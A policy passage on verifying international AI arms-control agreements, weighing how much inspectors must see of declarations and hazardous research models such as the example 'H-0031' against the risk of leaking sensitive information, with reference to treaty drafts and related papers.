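Some leakage is unavoidable, because inspectors who learn nothing cannot verify anything. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman regard this as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without endangering the state. If it reveals too much, the state may prefer an arms race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies their argument to AI, adds two conditions from a related paper by Vaynman and Volpe. Inspectors have to look more closely when permitted and forbidden versions of a technology are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets when the technology is closely integrated with other activities.

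Hazardous research models are hard to inspect without revealing other work. H-0031, for example, looks almost exactly like Alder-7B, so inspectors have to examine it closely. It is also kept with the laboratory's other research, much of which they could see while examining it.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would expose sensitive information, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse. Their draft would require the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, including declarations and inspection results. They expect both governments to insist on judging compliance for themselves. Sharing everything is hard to reconcile with other parts of the draft, under which inspectors are asked to pass on only what is relevant and to keep as much sensitive information as possible confidential.

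*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that states could tolerate an imperfect balance. It considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give, but regards a race to superintelligence as self-defeating. A state that believed the race was self-defeating would accept more exposure than it would for an ordinary weapon.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* builds confidentiality into its verification design, arguing that earlier agreements depended on avoiding serious leaks. It singles out declarations of how companies use their computers as a particular concern, since these would contain weights and algorithms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that admitting an adversary to a joint AI project would create an unacceptable risk of espionage, but that the project could still reassure adversaries through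 remote monitoring and zero-knowledge proofs. For governments that find even arms control too risky now, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends developing AI cautiously and continuing to talk.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a government would believe a yes-or-no answer from a machine or inspectorate it does not control. If it would, it does not need to read its rival's declarations. Otherwise, an agreement may require unfiltered access, at least until the confidential methods have survived serious attempts to break them.

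The argument from superintelligence is also weaker for small research models than for large training runs. Hiding H-0031 would not bring anyone closer to superintelligence, so that danger is not a reason to disclose much about it. A rival government would gain little from the entry because it could make a similar model in fifteen minutes, but a criminal with a leaked copy might gain a good deal. So for most entries, sending everything to two governments would create more places for a leak to start without adding much assurance. Models built on a company's strongest unreleased system are the difficult case, because rival governments would be least willing to accept just a yes or no, and the company would have the most to lose from telling them more.
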